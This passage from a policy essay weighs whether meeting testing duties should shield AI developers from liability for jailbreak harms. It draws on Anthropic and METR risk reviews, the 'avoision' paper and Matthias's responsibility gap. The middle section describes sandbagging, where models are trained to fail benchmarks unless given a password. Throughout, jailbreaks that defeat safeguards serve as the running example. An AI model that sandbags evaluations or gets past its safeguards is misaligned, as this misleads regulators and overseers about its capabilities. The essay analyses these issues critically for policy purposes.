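The review was fairly light, since it relied only on the internal version of the report, and it dealt with misalignment, not jailbreaks. It still shows a weakness in any shield that depends on documents. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its methods might not have revealed an error. If Anthropic used the same methods on a more capable model, it could produce an equally impressive report about a dangerous system. The laws on frontier models generally require less detail than Anthropic gave, so a court would learn even less from an ordinary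 compliance file.

METR has found similar problems in another part of Anthropic's assessments, which covers the risk that AI will automate AI research. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

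*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. A developer can thus sincerely describe a safeguard in published documents while part of it isn't working. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, and a rule shouldn't punish the disclosure more than the gap itself.

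Developers might also comply in ways that defeat a law's purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion. The paper looks for tactics that would satisfy the letter of the EU AI Act, undermine its aims and save the company money. It cites estimates that compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, so the savings could be considerable.

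Several of the tactics concern the rules for models with systemic risk. A developer could choose benchmarks on which its model looks less capable, which Yew and colleagues call benchmark shopping. It could train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model has nearly the same abilities but stays below the threshold of 10^25 operations. It could also make the model deliberately underperform in tests, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers have trained language models to do badly on selected benchmarks unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions only during official tests.

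These are mostly predictions, many of them supported with examples from other fields. The paper acknowledges that little such behaviour had been documented under the Act so far. Sandbagging also fits poorly among lawful tactics, because a developer that rigged its tests and sent the results to the Commission would surely be giving it misleading information.

A shield would change which of these tactics are worthwhile. A developer that keeps its model below the threshold escapes the testing duties, but it couldn't claim protection for having met them, so a shield might lead some companies to accept the duties. Developers subject to the duties would have more to gain from easy tests, because passing them would save both the cost of harder tests and millions in expected damages.

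Something like this may already happen with published promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" weaker than its own safety policy. Calvin says the framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

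Amodei has a point, because a company that faces a fine for every departure from its framework needs room to change its methods. But if keeping the framework's promises also blocked damages claims, the weaker document would matter most.

### Partial protection

Legislators could give a compliant developer some protection without making it immune. One option is a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, as an early version of California's SB 813 provided. Ball offers this as an alternative to his full safe harbour, along with a cap on the harm for which a developer is liable.

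The effect of a presumption depends on how hard it is to rebut. Suppose it lowered the victims' chance of proving a preventable harm from 60% to 30%. In the earlier example, the developer's gain from the extra testing would fall from $1.4 million to $200,000, so the testing would still be worthwhile. If the presumption lowered their chance to 20%, the developer would save money by skipping the testing. Victims should therefore be able to rebut the presumption by identifying a specific precaution that was known and affordable at the time and would probably have stopped the attack. That would give a careful developer some protection from being judged in hindsight without excusing an obvious omission.

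A second compromise protects only developers that have passed an independent audit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which opposes building superhuman AI, proposes strict liability for the systems that combine the most autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability if an agency or accredited auditor approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The design is clever because a developer that passed would still be liable for negligence, so it would have a reason to do any extra testing that it would be negligent to skip.

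The proposal's conditions are very demanding, though. The system would have to be provably safe, or a risk analysis would have to show negligible expected harm. Nobody can prove that a current frontier model resists jailbreaks, and a 1% chance of a $400 million harm is not negligible. An auditor would face pressure to either refuse every developer or approve weak arguments.

Audit-based protection also requires an auditor that attacks the model. An Illinois audit wouldn't be enough, because it mainly checks whether a developer kept its promises. The court would also need to see what the auditor saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to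 keep the evidence from the public, but a developer that wants protection from a claim should have to show it to the judge, under seal if necessary.

A third condition would remove protection when a developer knows about a flaw and leaves it open. Knowledge has to include what reasonable monitoring would have revealed, or a company could keep its protection by never reading the forums where flaws are discussed. The condition should apply only to a specific technique, and only once the developer has had a reasonable time to respond. Without these limits, every developer would lose protection on the day of release, because all of them know that language models are vulnerable to prompt injection in general and none can fully fix this.

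These conditions work best together, because an audit before release does not cover a jailbreak published four months later, and a rule about known flaws does not make a developer search for unknown ones. If the presumption in a developer's favor required both a real adversarial audit and a quick response to new attacks, it would be hard to obtain through paperwork alone. Some victims would still go uncompensated, so the presumption needs to be backed by a compensation fund or compulsory insurance.

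### Blame and the responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can deserve blame for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could understand and control what produced it. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, so if it behaves differently, either the maker built it badly or the operator misused it.

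A machine that learns is different because its behaviour comes partly from its training and experience, and its maker may be unable to predict that behaviour even in principle. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines' actions to be responsible for them. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

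When a user jailbreaks a model to make a weapon, someone is still responsible, since the user is plainly to blame. But a bank that leaves its vault open is careless even though the thief is guilty, and the developer may likewise also be to blame, because one party's guilt doesn't by itself reduce another's.

The argument also relies on an ambiguity in "unpredictable". A developer can predict that some prompts will probably defeat its safeguards, even if it can't predict which ones. We expect a zookeeper to inspect the tiger's fence without knowing when the tiger will try to escape. Developers have even less excuse, because the literature on jailbreaks is large and their own testers keep finding new ones.

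Testing duties build on this difference by focusing on people's decisions rather than the model's output. Managers control how many days testers get, whether anyone tests the fixes by attacking them, and whether to release a model after a bad result. A developer that chose not to look for flaws can't defend itself by saying a flaw was unforeseeable. Records of those decisions also help show who was responsible in a large company, where each person could otherwise blame someone else.

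This answers Matthias for most careless developers, but it leaves the case of a developer that tested well, fixed what it found and responded quickly, and was still defeated by a wholly new technique. Nobody at the company did anything wrong in testing. One could call the result an accident and accept that only the criminal is to blame for some harms.

Meeting its testing duties should not automatically shield a developer from blame when it releases one of the most dangerous models. The developer knew that its tests couldn't rule out a jailbreak, and it released the model anyway. Carmakers also sell products that they know will kill some people, and most of us don't blame them for each death, because the benefits are large, the risks are familiar and the worst accident is limited. But if a successful jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people, good testing may not justify releasing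 the model at all. If the release was unjustified, the developer is to blame for it even if it met its testing duties.

The duty could also be too weak to excuse much. A statute sets the same minimum for every developer, but moral blame can also depend on what a particular company knew. If its engineers privately thought the required tests were useless against the attacks they were seeing, passing those tests doesn't excuse the company.

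A developer that deserves no blame may still have to explain what happened and help put it right. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong but still owes the owner compensation. The comparison isn't exact, because the hiker damages the cabin on purpose and a developer doesn't intend the attack.

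The duty to explain is the easier one to justify. Usually only the developer has the logs, the test results and the model, so if it stays silent, victims can't learn what happened and other developers can't fix the same weakness. A shield that ended lawsuits would remove one of the main ways to make developers disclose that information, unless the legislature required an investigation and a report in exchange.

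The duty to compensate is more controversial, because a knife manufacturer doesn't pay for stabbings and a careful AI developer may seem no more responsible for a weapon that a criminal made with its model. But there are reasons to make the developer share the loss even when it was careful. Unlike the knife manufacturer, it claims that its product will resist misuse. A knife manufacturer also loses control of its knives when it sells them, while a developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, change the product every day, and earn money from each use. These reasons are weaker for a developer that has given away its model's weights, although it chose to give up control of the model.

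### The jailbreak example: who deserves blame

Suppose that the developer's three weeks of testing and two repairs met every legal duty.

If the third jailbreak used a new technique published only hours before the attack, the developer probably deserves no blame for the flaw. It should still explain how the safeguards failed, block the technique and check for variants. The victims would probably lose a negligence claim under a well-designed presumption, so a compensation fund matters most in this version of the case.

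Releasing the repaired model was reasonable if a second round of testing found nothing. If there was no second round, the managers risked other people's safety by releasing a model that could help make a chemical weapon. A statute that didn't require more testing might protect the company in court, but the managers would still be to blame for taking that risk.

If staff ignored the published jailbreak for six weeks, the developer knew what the flaw was and could have acted, so there is no responsibility gap. Any legal protection should have lapsed well before the attack.

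Finally, suppose the developer promised to have outsiders attack its repairs and didn't, but the third jailbreak was unrelated to either repair. Even if the developer wins in court for that reason, it deserves blame for breaking its promise, and it would deserve just as much if nobody had found the third jailbreak.
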